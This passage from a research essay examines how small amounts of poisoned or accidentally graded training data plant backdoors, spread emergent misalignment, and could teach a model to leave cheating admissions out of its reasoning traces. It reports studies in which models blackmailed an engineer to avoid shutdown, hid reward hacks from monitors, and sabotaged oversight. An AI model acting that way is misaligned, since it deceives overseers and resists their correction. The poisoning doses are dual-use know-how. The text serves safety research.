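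The amount of ordinary data made little difference. One three-billion-parameter model reached 73.5% after training on the poisoned tasks alone and 74.4% when they were mixed with the maths problems, so reducing the poisoned share from 100% to about 2.4% did not weaken the backdoor.

However, the 200 tasks gave the model about 8,000 scored attempts from which to learn the backdoor, because it made eight attempts at each task and went through the data five times. Guo and colleagues had also chosen the tasks on which other models' results varied the most. Without that selection, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 43%. This drop makes sense under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. In an accidental exposure, nobody selects episodes for how much the model can learn from them, and many may belong to groups in which the grader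 gives every trace the same reward.

### Poisoning reasoning traces

Two studies altered only the reasoning traces in fine-tuning data and left the questions and correct answers alone. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered about 1% of the traces. In one test, the altered traces solved chemistry problems but also included favourable references to a VPN service. The trained model then recommended the service to people who asked about online privacy, although the training data had no questions about privacy. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. The team worked mainly with a 14-billion-parameter model and a dataset of 1,000 traces, so 1% was ten traces.

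This poisoning result is the closest to an untriggered reasoning habit, because the user doesn't have to include a special phrase. But the subject of the question partly acts as a trigger, because the altered traces connected the service with privacy and the researchers then asked about privacy. The result doesn't show that ten traces can change how a model reasons about everything.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, had less success in changing answers. They added between 60 and 210 altered traces to 1,000 ordinary ones and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the mixture. In the altered traces, the reasoning switched partway through from one problem to another. As the poisoning rate rose from 5.7% to 17.4%, the share of test traces that contained such a switch rose from 10% to 64%, but the share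 of altered answers rose only from 3% to 14%. The model often abandoned the wrong problem when it began its answer. Because the amount of ordinary data stayed the same, the number and share of altered traces rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The difference between the two results may come from how much the planted habit conflicts with the task. Recommending a VPN fits a question about privacy, but solving the wrong problem conflicts with the question asked. Leaving an admission out of a trace is more like recommending the VPN. Foerster and colleagues' results also show that training can change what a model writes in its trace without changing most of its answers. Obfuscation similarly separates the trace from the answer, although their model was not hiding anything.

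### Ordinary RL on a poisoned model

A small amount of poison can also have a delayed effect. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to give models a weak tendency to consult an outside server that supplied correct answers. Before RL, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 consulted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. After RL with ordinary tasks and rewards, they consulted it in 40% to 98% of cases on training tasks and 13% to 30% on unfamiliar ones. In one run, Qwen3-8B showed no sign of the habit during the first 144 steps but used the server almost every time by step 300.

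RL amplified the habit because attempts that used the server scored higher. A habit unrelated to reward would not have spread in this way, and one that lowered the score would have declined. The model also had to try the habit now and then. When Lai and colleagues started from a model with a weaker version of it, the same 600 steps of RL failed to amplify it. (They give that model's poisoning rate as 2%, although an appendix puts all the rates below 1%.)

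Lai and colleagues also compared habits with and without a trigger. On Qwen3-8B, a triggered habit took hold with 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while an untriggered one needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level. They suggest that an untriggered habit has to overcome the model's strong tendency to answer every question directly. RL can still amplify an untriggered habit trained on fewer examples, as it did in other runs after 500 examples on Qwen3-8B and 100 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

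The effects of poisoned pretraining data may not last through later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models went through pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and GRPO. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the final success rate was 20%, where a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts showed the behaviour. With 0.01% or 0.0005% poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Both of these lower poisoning rates are still above the 0.00016% that was enough to produce gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a more complicated behaviour needs more poison or is easier for later training to remove.

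| Study | Training | Models | Poison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.6–13 billion parameters | 250 documents (0.0035% to 0.00016%) | Backdoor at every size; 100 documents failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 examples among 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% success |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | 4 billion | 25–3,181 examples | No success below 750, whatever the share |
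| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only | 7 and 13 billion | 0.5% (212 comparisons) | Reward model preferred harmful responses |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then RL | 7 and 13 billion | 5% (about 2,100 comparisons) | Language model learned the backdoor |
| Guo and colleagues | RL with verifiable rewards | 1.5–14 billion | 200 tasks (about 2%) | 60–84% success |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Fine-tuning on traces | 1.5–14 billion | About 1% of traces | Over 70% success, no trigger phrase |
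| Foerster and colleagues | Fine-tuning on traces | 32 billion | 60–210 traces (5.7–17.4%) | 10–64% of traces altered, 3–14% of answers |
| Lai and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then ordinary RL | Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | From 9 to about 3,000 examples | Habit rose from at most 0.2% to 40–98% on training tasks |

### Whether the rest of training pushes back

The number of poisoned examples matters most when nothing else in the data counteracts them, as with a rare trigger phrase. Ordinary examples don't contain the phrase, so they don't teach the model a different response to it, and adding more of them changes little.

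When a habit has no trigger, ordinary data counteracts it, so in plain imitation the habit's share of the data determines how common it becomes. Suppose 1% of the traces in a fine-tuning set contain a phrase, and nothing about the question predicts which ones. The model predicts the data best if it uses the phrase in 1% of its traces, whether the set contains a thousand traces or a million. This doesn't mean that a narrow set of examples can only have narrow effects.

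RL doesn't train a model to match how often something appears in its data, so ungraded episodes oppose a change in the trace only if the change affects their rewards. They give the model no reason to keep a passing remark about power, so, drift penalties aside, the number of deductions for the remark matters more than the share of episodes with a deduction. But if a doubt helps the model find mistakes, the ungraded episodes keep rewarding it, so the share matters. The 250-document result is therefore a better guide to thoughts the model doesn't need than to thoughts that help it.

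### How far a change would spread

Backdoor experiments mostly show narrow changes. In Lai and colleagues' triggered experiments, the habit appeared in none of Qwen3-8B's responses to untriggered prompts and in about 7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In *SilentCall*, the ordinary examples kept the habit confined to triggered inputs.

In a grading accident, the type of task could act as a trigger. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, might leave admissions out of its reasoning only in the three areas where reward code could read its traces. The poisoning experiments make such a local change plausible even if the affected share of the run is tiny. They offer much less support for a change in how the model reasons everywhere, which would have to persist through training on all the other tasks.

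### What the model has to write first

An attacker who poisons text decides what the model will see and uses all 250 documents to teach the same lesson, while a grader can only react to what the model writes. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, graders with access to 8% of the episodes would receive about 426,000 traces. If one trace in 1,000 contained an admission, they would see 426 admissions, and if they marked down one in ten of those, they would impose about 43 penalties. In a run of 500 million episodes, the same assumptions give 4,000 penalties.

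Each of these penalties gives the model less information than a poisoned document does. A document shows the model which token to produce at every position, while a penalty lowers one score for a trace that may contain thousands of tokens, most of them unrelated to the admission. Guo and colleagues found that about 50 fine-tuning examples planted their backdoor as well as 200 RL tasks, which involved 8,000 scored attempts. Accidental penalties are probably even less efficient, because a grader may punish an admission in one episode and ignore it in the next.

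RL also adds habits differently from how it removes them. Each time it rewards a new habit, the model tries the habit more often and earns more rewards for it, which fits the sudden rise in Lai and colleagues' experiment. But as a penalized thought becomes rarer, RL has fewer chances to penalize it. The poisoning results may therefore understate how many episodes it takes to eliminate an admission of cheating. However, if hidden cheating earns more reward than open cheating, hiding it is a new habit that can grow the same way use of the server did.

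Fine-tuning on an older model's traces resembles poisoning more closely than accidental grading does. The new model imitates complete traces, so it doesn't have to discover anything by trial and error. Filtering also removes the same kinds of thoughts throughout the data, and few counterexamples remain. Anthropic has not said which thoughts, if any, its filters made rarer in the transcripts that helped train Mythos Preview.

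## How large a share of fine-tuning data turns a narrow habit into a general one

A planted backdoor mostly affects a model's behaviour only when its trigger is present, but some narrow training data changes behaviour on subjects absent from that data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general, often worse than in its training examples.

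If reasoning habits spread in the same way, grading traces in a few kinds of task could change how a model reasons in every kind. Several experiments on emergent misalignment mix bad examples with good ones in known proportions, so they show how a general effect grows with the share of bad examples. These experiments mostly measure answers, so they don't directly test whether reasoning habits spread.

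### Why bad advice about cars leads to bank robbery

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when they asked it how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

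To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing the feature in the misaligned models made them behave better.

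Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on it strengthens that character and makes its other behaviours more likely too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in previously well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

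A narrow habit may become general by more than one route. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. For each copy, the researchers found the direction in its internal activity that corresponded to misalignment. Removing the medical copy's direction from that copy reduced its misalignment, but removing the code copy's direction from it increased its misalignment. If both datasets had simply strengthened the same character, removing either direction should have reduced misalignment.

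### Mixing bad examples with good ones

Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500), and even then the misalignment was mild. Because the dataset's size was fixed, the number and share of bad examples rose together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

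The model's internal activity changed at a much smaller share of bad examples than its behavior did. When only 5% of the examples (300) were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

A steady change inside a model can look like a threshold when its answers are tested. In a hypothetical example, the log-odds of a malicious answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a non-malicious one) rise in a straight line from −10 when none of the fine-tuning data is bad to −2 when all of it is.

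| Share of bad data | Log-odds of a malicious answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 0.005% |
| 5% | −9.6 | 0.007% |
| 25% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 50% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 75% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 100% | −2 | 11.9% |

Suppose each additional bad example in the fine-tuning data raises the log-odds of a bad answer by the same amount. A test with a few thousand answers would still probably find nothing when 5% of the data is bad and a clear problem when 75% is. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a score of zero at a low percentage is weak evidence that the bad data had no effect.

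### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested for hidden effects by changing the prompts. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked the same questions again with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code examples.

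In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the good examples were safe recipes for other dishes. The cue was a mention of fishing or the sea. The table compares these results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Bad data | Good data | Model | Share of bad data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training data |
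|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Correct health advice | GPT-4o | 25% | First appear | – |
| Insecure code | Secure code | GPT-4o | 75% | First appear, mild | – |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
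| Poisonous fish recipes | Safe recipes | GPT-4o | 20% | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |

With the cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data and 25.0% when it made up 90%, so most of the effect was already present at the lower share. If the rate had grown in proportion to the share of insecure code, it would have been only about 5.6% at the lower share. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment when given the cue.

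The average also hides odd curves for individual questions. For example, when GPT-4o was asked what it would wish for, its misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and found that chance did not explain the difference between the peak and the trough.

Fine-tuning data that was 75% insecure code produced misaligned answers to ordinary questions in one study, while 90% produced almost none in the other. The teams used different questions and graders, which may partly explain the gap, but their good data also differed. Wang and colleagues paired secure and insecure answers with the same kind of request, so the model couldn't tell from the prompt which to expect. When the good data is chat, a model can learn to behave badly only around code. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property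 of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds this kind of separation even without any good data, when every bad example contains a trigger.

The companies' exposed shares, about 1% to 8%, are below the shares at which either team found misalignment on ordinary questions. That range includes 5%, the share at which the persona feature rose and a problem appeared on cued questions. But while every bad example in these datasets shows the bad behavior, many exposed episodes probably put no pressure on the trace, so the share of episodes that did may be well below any share in the table.

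### Effects of the same dose can differ

The share of bad data is a poor guide to how much misalignment it will cause if some examples have much more effect than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% subset of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. Format matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that misalignment fell sharply when researchers rewrote requests for advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, without changing the content.

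The resulting misalignment is also uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal response to each question before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers afterward. So the damage depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. Two models trained with the same percentage of graded episodes could likewise respond differently if their reasoning habits differed at the start.

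Good data can quickly reverse the general effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after it had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. When a 14-billion-parameter model trained on alternating bad and good data, misalignment rose sharply as soon as the bad data began and fell soon after the good data returned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which reports this result, suggests that the effect may therefore be brittle and superficial.

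But the effect lasts longer on prompts that resemble the narrow training data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, the models passed the ordinary test for misalignment but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. If reasoning habits behave similarly, the ungraded majority of a training run could restore a model's usual reasoning on most tasks, but not fully on tasks like the graded ones.

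### Whether the reasoning changes too

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in the reasoning model o3-mini. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers in a narrow field, such as health advice or code, and a second rewarded accurate ones for comparison. As training went on, the models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned on unrelated questions.

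Their reasoning traces also changed. The original o3-mini often reminded itself that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training on inaccurate answers, models sometimes adopted another character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for accuracy did. Narrow rewards can therefore change how a model reasons about unrelated questions, but these rewards applied throughout training rather than in a small fraction of it. The change also made the traces more revealing, because a monitor can use a phrase like "bad boy" as a warning.

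The best evidence that hidden reasoning can spread comes from the word-penalty experiments by Skaf and colleagues, in which the model also disguised names that were not penalized. But its use of plain names stopped falling at an intermediate level, where the model balanced the penalty against how useful names were for answering the questions.

It is less clear how far this kind of generalisation reaches, because the new names appeared in the same kind of story and played the same role as the old ones. Skaf and colleagues worry that a penalty on something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a model to disguise more serious thoughts, but they did not test this. They also leave open whether a model that learns to hide a reward hack in one environment would hide hacks in others.

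Another of their experiments suggests that a model may change its reasoning only as much as it has to. When they penalised the asterisk in multiplication problems, the model wrote "times" instead. When they banned that word and several alternatives, it used a raised dot, and when they banned about 70 synonyms, it used a Unicode symbol that looks like an asterisk. A person could still follow the calculation each time, and the model showed no sign of becoming more reluctant to write down its working in general.

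### Training that stays narrow

Trained behaviour often doesn't spread as far as developers want. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the Claude 4 models' failures largely to gaps in their safety training. Most of that training was chats in which the model had no tools, and the good behaviour it taught did not carry over well enough when the models worked as agents.

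The team first tried to fix this with about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
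| Similar dilemmas, assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas could nearly eliminate the misaligned actions in these tests, but it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Anthropic used such data for only two released models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

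Training on the advice data, in which the user faces the ethical choice and the model only discusses it, led to better audit results. The quality of the data was critical, and the misalignment rate rose to 19% when the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although few of them resembled the test. On a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

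These results fit the persona explanation. A discussion of why blackmail is wrong reveals much more about an assistant's character than declining one kind of bait does. Bad medical advice also suggests a character, which may be why training on it changes other behavior so easily. A trace without an admission of cheating suggests very little, because most honest traces contain no such admission either. If the persona explanation is right, learning to leave out the admission should have mostly narrow effects.

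Actively hiding a cheat could be different because it suggests a deceptive character. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, although they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. If accidental grading rewards models for cheating and concealing it in the trace, the concealment might generalise along with the deception. The evidence for this is indirect because the experiment trained models to cheat but did not penalise them for admitting it.

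The *Teaching Claude Why* datasets in the table had no reasoning traces, because Anthropic had turned extended thinking off. The "reasoning" that helped was the model's explanation to the user. The experiments show that a model's actions can improve narrowly or broadly, but they don't measure whether a habit in the reasoning trace would spread the same way.

Writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) similarly judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic chooses that training carefully and wants it to work everywhere, so it would be somewhat surprising if occasional accidental grading had a broader effect. However, emergent misalignment shows that training can cause a general change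 nobody intended.

### What fine-tuning can tell us about reinforcement learning

Most of the mixture experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce text it is given, whereas RL can only make the model's own attempts more or less likely. This difference affects how many examples it takes to add a habit or remove one, but not in the same way.

In a simple model, a trace contains a certain thought with probability *p*. The table shows how much one example or attempt changes the log-odds of that thought on average, with the same step size throughout and a reward or penalty of one point.

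| Training signal | Average push | When *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a trace with the thought | 1 − *p* | +0.999 |
| RL that rewards the thought | *p*(1 − *p*) | +0.001 |
| Fine-tuning on a trace without the thought | −*p* | −0.001 |
| RL that penalises the thought | −*p*(1 − *p*) | −0.001 |

Fine-tuning is about a thousand times as efficient as RL at adding this rare thought, because RL can reinforce it only when the model produces it. The two are about equally slow at removing it. Experiments that teach GPT-4o to write insecure code or poisonous recipes therefore greatly overstate how quickly RL could introduce something equally unusual, though not necessarily how quickly it could remove an admission. GRPO would change the RL figures because it divides by the spread of rewards.

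The calculation covers only the thought itself, and a change may spread differently depending on where the training text came from. Dubiński and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on its own responses with fine-tuning it on responses from elsewhere. Their training prompts presented the bad behaviour as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Models trained on their own responses tended to show less misalignment when given a cue, but they still showed some. Adding reasoning traces to responses from elsewhere also reduced it. RL trains a reasoning model on its own responses, including the traces, so ordinary fine-tuning experiments may exaggerate how far a habit would spread in RL.

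In the o3-mini experiments, misalignment spread even though the model received only scores, so a general change doesn't require giving the model text to imitate. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally. Leaving a thought out of a reasoning trace may be harder to specify, and their graders did not reward doing so.

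The starting model also seems to matter more in RL than in fine-tuning. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training made little difference in the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because RL builds on what the model already does. By the same reasoning, grading might have a larger effect on a model that already leaves many thoughts out of its reasoning traces, since there would be more such traces to reinforce.

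RL can also spread good habits. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated an OpenAI study that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness about the model's own thinking. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, the traits improved in fields outside the training data, and so did scores on general alignment tests. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They attribute this mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

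Samyani and Jozdien trained their model for 100 steps of 512 attempts each, or 51,200 in total. That is about 1% of the attempts in a run the size of R1-Zero's, so a small fraction of a large run could contain enough RL to change a model's general behaviour. But they designed their rewards to favour the same traits across many scenarios, while a grader that is accidentally shown reasoning traces may react to a doubt in one episode, an admission in another and nothing in the next hundred.

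## Whether the effect depends on how consistent the pressure is

Two graders can grade the same fraction of episodes and change the same number of scores, yet have very different effects on a model if one is less consistent. Consistency here means how reliably a grader pushes the same feature of the reasoning trace in the same direction. Suppose a strict grader takes a point off whenever a trace includes an admission of taking a shortcut, which happens 1,000 times in a training run. An erratic grader also changes 1,000 scores because of such admissions, but it sometimes takes a point off for misconduct and sometimes adds one for honesty. The strict grader discourages admissions all 1,000 times, while most of the erratic grader's changes cancel out.

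### How a habit gains or loses ground

The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues use to track traits that nobody rewards, takes only a few lines to derive. Let *w* be a trace's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Let *s* be how strongly the trace shows a habit before the update, and *s*′ how strongly it does so afterwards. Averaging over the traces the model wrote before the update,

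change in the habit = average(*w* × *s*′) − average(*s*)

= [average(*w* × *s*) − average(*s*)] + average(*w* × (*s*′ − *s*))

= covariance of *w* and *s* + average(*w* × (*s*′ − *s*))

The last line follows because probabilities add up to 1, so *w* averages 1. The expression in square brackets is then a covariance by definition. This first term is called selection. For example, suppose 20% of traces contain a doubt and an update makes each of them 1% less likely. The covariance is −0.002, so the share of traces with doubts falls to 19.8%.

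The second term, transmission, covers changes in the properties of a given trace. It is zero for any property a reader can check from the text alone, such as whether the trace contains the word "cheat". But it can be nonzero for how informative a trace is. If a model starts using "R" to mean heads, as in the coin task of Skaf and colleagues, a trace containing "R" has a new meaning even though its wording is the same.

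Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting, because one can calculate *w* only after the update. Forecasting needs a rule for how training changes the probabilities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, gives one for GRPO:

log-weight gained per batch = learning constant × prevalence × mean advantage

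The log-weight sets how likely a behaviour is relative to the alternatives, and the difference between two log-weights is the log-odds. Prevalence, π, is the share of attempts that show the behaviour. It appears in the rule because RL can only reinforce or discourage attempts the model makes.

Suppose attempts with a habit score *g* standard deviations higher than attempts without it, so that *g* is negative for a penalty. Advantages average zero within a group, so attempts with the habit have a mean advantage of *g*(1 − π) and the others −*g*π. Multiplying each by its prevalence shows that the two log-weights move by equal amounts in opposite directions, which gives

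change in log-odds per batch = 2 × learning constant × *g* × π(1 − π)

Reflection AI calls this a replicator-type equation, after a model from population genetics. To use it, the company measured π and *g* on a few dozen groups of attempts before RL began, and fitted the learning constant to one completed run. With the same constant, a companion equation for the reward predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based on the best score the model could reach in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46.

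The equation for behaviours also predicted whether different misbehaviours would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI used the predictions to suppress habits in the model's answers, such as unnecessary formatting. The company says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning of the part of Beam trained for agentic tasks. Applying the equation to reasoning traces is therefore an extrapolation, although its derivation doesn't depend on where in the text a habit appears.

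*SimHack* (2026) forecasts reward hacking in a similar way. It starts from how often a model solves a task, cheats or does something else before RL, then simulates how the log-odds of these behaviours change. If a behaviour never appeared in the sample, the simulator assigns it a small positive probability, because its log-odds would otherwise be undefined.

### What inconsistency costs

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a model's traces contain a doubt, the learning constant is 0.01, and graders that can read the trace score an attempt one standard deviation lower if it contains a doubt. Reducing the share of traces with a doubt from 50% to 5% means lowering the log-odds of a doubt by 2.94.

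If every batch lowered the log-odds by 0.01, this would take 294 batches. Under Reflection AI's rule it would take about 1,240, because the push weakens as doubts become rare. The table also gives the share of traces that would still contain a doubt after 10,400 batches, the length of the R1-Zero run.

| Pressure on doubts | Batches to reach 5%, steady push | Batches to reach 5%, Reflection AI's rule | Traces with doubts after 10,400 batches, same rule |
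|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode, always downward | 294 | 1,240 | 0.5% |
| 8% of episodes, always downward | 3,680 | 15,500 | 7.8% |
| 8% of episodes, nine-tenths cancels out | 36,800 | 155,000 | 40% |

In every column, grading 8% of the episodes instead of all of them makes the change 12.5 times slower, and if inconsistent grading cancels nine-tenths of the pressure, the change is ten times slower again. For that much to cancel, the grader would have to lower the score for 55 of every 100 doubts and raise it by the same amount for the other 45. Someone who read a few dozen of its verdicts would probably conclude that doubts had no effect on the score, but a long enough run would still make them rarer.

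If the grader reacted completely at random, the net push would grow with the square root of the number of reactions, so 10,000 reactions would typically leave a net push of about 100 in an unpredictable direction. With a 55–45 split, 10,000 reactions leave a net push of about 1,000, give or take 100. After 100 reactions, the same bias would leave a net push of 10, give or take 10, and chance could easily hide it. A slight bias therefore matters more in a long training run than in a short experiment. Redwood Research's linear rule measures pressure by the spread of the score changes, so it doesn't distinguish a biased grader from a random one.

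A drift penalty can limit how far a habit moves as well as how fast. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses RL with unreliable rewards, shows that the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the reference model, more strongly the further they have moved. The habit settles where this pull equals the push from grading. If consistently grading every episode held doubts at 5% under such a penalty, grading 8% of episodes would hold them at about 44%, and losing nine-tenths of that smaller pressure would leave them at 49%.

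### Small deductions that count in full

So far the example has measured the penalty in standard deviations of the reward. But a grader deducts points, and because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, the size of a deduction can be a poor guide to its effect. The table shows groups of eight attempts in which the grader deducts points from one passing attempt because of its trace.

| Other attempts in the group | Deduction | Advantage of the marked-down attempt | Advantage of the other passing attempts |
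|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pass | 0.01 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Seven pass | 0.5 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Three pass, four fail | 0.01 | +0.98 | +1.00 |
| Three pass, four fail | 0.5 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

When attempts otherwise score the same, a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as much as half a point. A grader that consistently scores attempts slightly lower for using some phrase could therefore have its largest effect on easy tasks.

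The division also partly offsets the slowdown as a habit becomes rare, because it penalizes each attempt that shows the habit more heavily when fewer attempts in the group show it. If all eight attempts pass and four of them lose 0.01, each of those four gets an advantage of −1, compared with −2.65 when only one attempt loses it. This stops helping once the habit is so rare that most groups contain no examples of it.

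If all eight attempts lose the same amount, the deduction has no effect. Reflection AI used this when it trained Beam with a judge that compared each response with a fixed alternative. Such judges can favour whichever response comes first, so the company kept the order the same for every attempt at a given prompt, and the bias cancelled within the group.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) notes that some developers leave out the division. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives Dr. GRPO as an example, a variant that subtracts the group's average but doesn't rescale the result. With Dr. GRPO, the marked-down attempt in the all-passing group would have an advantage of about −0.009 for a deduction of 0.01 and −0.44 for a deduction of 0.5, so the size of the deduction would matter again.

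Developers also try to avoid groups in which every attempt does equally well, because the model learns nothing about the task from them. Reflection AI removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for its model, which would also remove many of the groups in which a tiny deduction counts in full. But a filter that discards groups with identical rewards would miss these groups if it ran after grading, because the deduction makes their rewards differ.

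Reflection AI also penalised Beam for the length of its responses. Passing attempts of different lengths therefore no longer earn identical rewards, and a deduction of 0.01 is only one source of difference between those rewards. The length penalty is also a very consistent pressure, because it applies across the run and always favours the shorter of two equally successful attempts. It should slightly discourage remarks that don't help with the task, even though no grader penalises such remarks. Beam's response lengths stayed broadly stable as long as the mix of tasks did, so the length penalty did not obviously strip out its reasoning.

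### Shortcuts that usually work

Soubki and colleagues tested consistency directly in their arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B by varying how often the suggested answer was right during training. The reward still depended only on correctness. Each run had 100 updates, with eight responses to each of 16 new questions. They ran every condition with three random seeds and measured how often the model switched its answer to follow a wrong suggestion.

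| Hints correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Copying the hint became a habit only when the hint was right more often than that. Every condition had the same number of training episodes, and all but the control had the same share of episodes with a hint, so the difference came from how consistently copying earned the reward.

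Consistency doesn't fully determine the outcome, since one run in three escaped the habit even when 90% of the hints were correct. This may be because, under Reflection AI's rule, when two behaviours have the same advantage, the more common one gains more log-weight and pulls further ahead. A small model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets more reward by copying, but if it happens to try calculating often enough early on, calculation may take over. (The model was able to learn to calculate, since the one trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.) If copying takes over, all eight responses to a question choose the same option and get the same reward. The advantages are then zero, so training doesn't push the model to stop copying.

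A consistent pressure too weak to determine the final habit could therefore still influence which way a run goes early in training, and two runs with the same graded fraction could end differently by chance. Three seeds per condition are too few to estimate how likely either outcome is.

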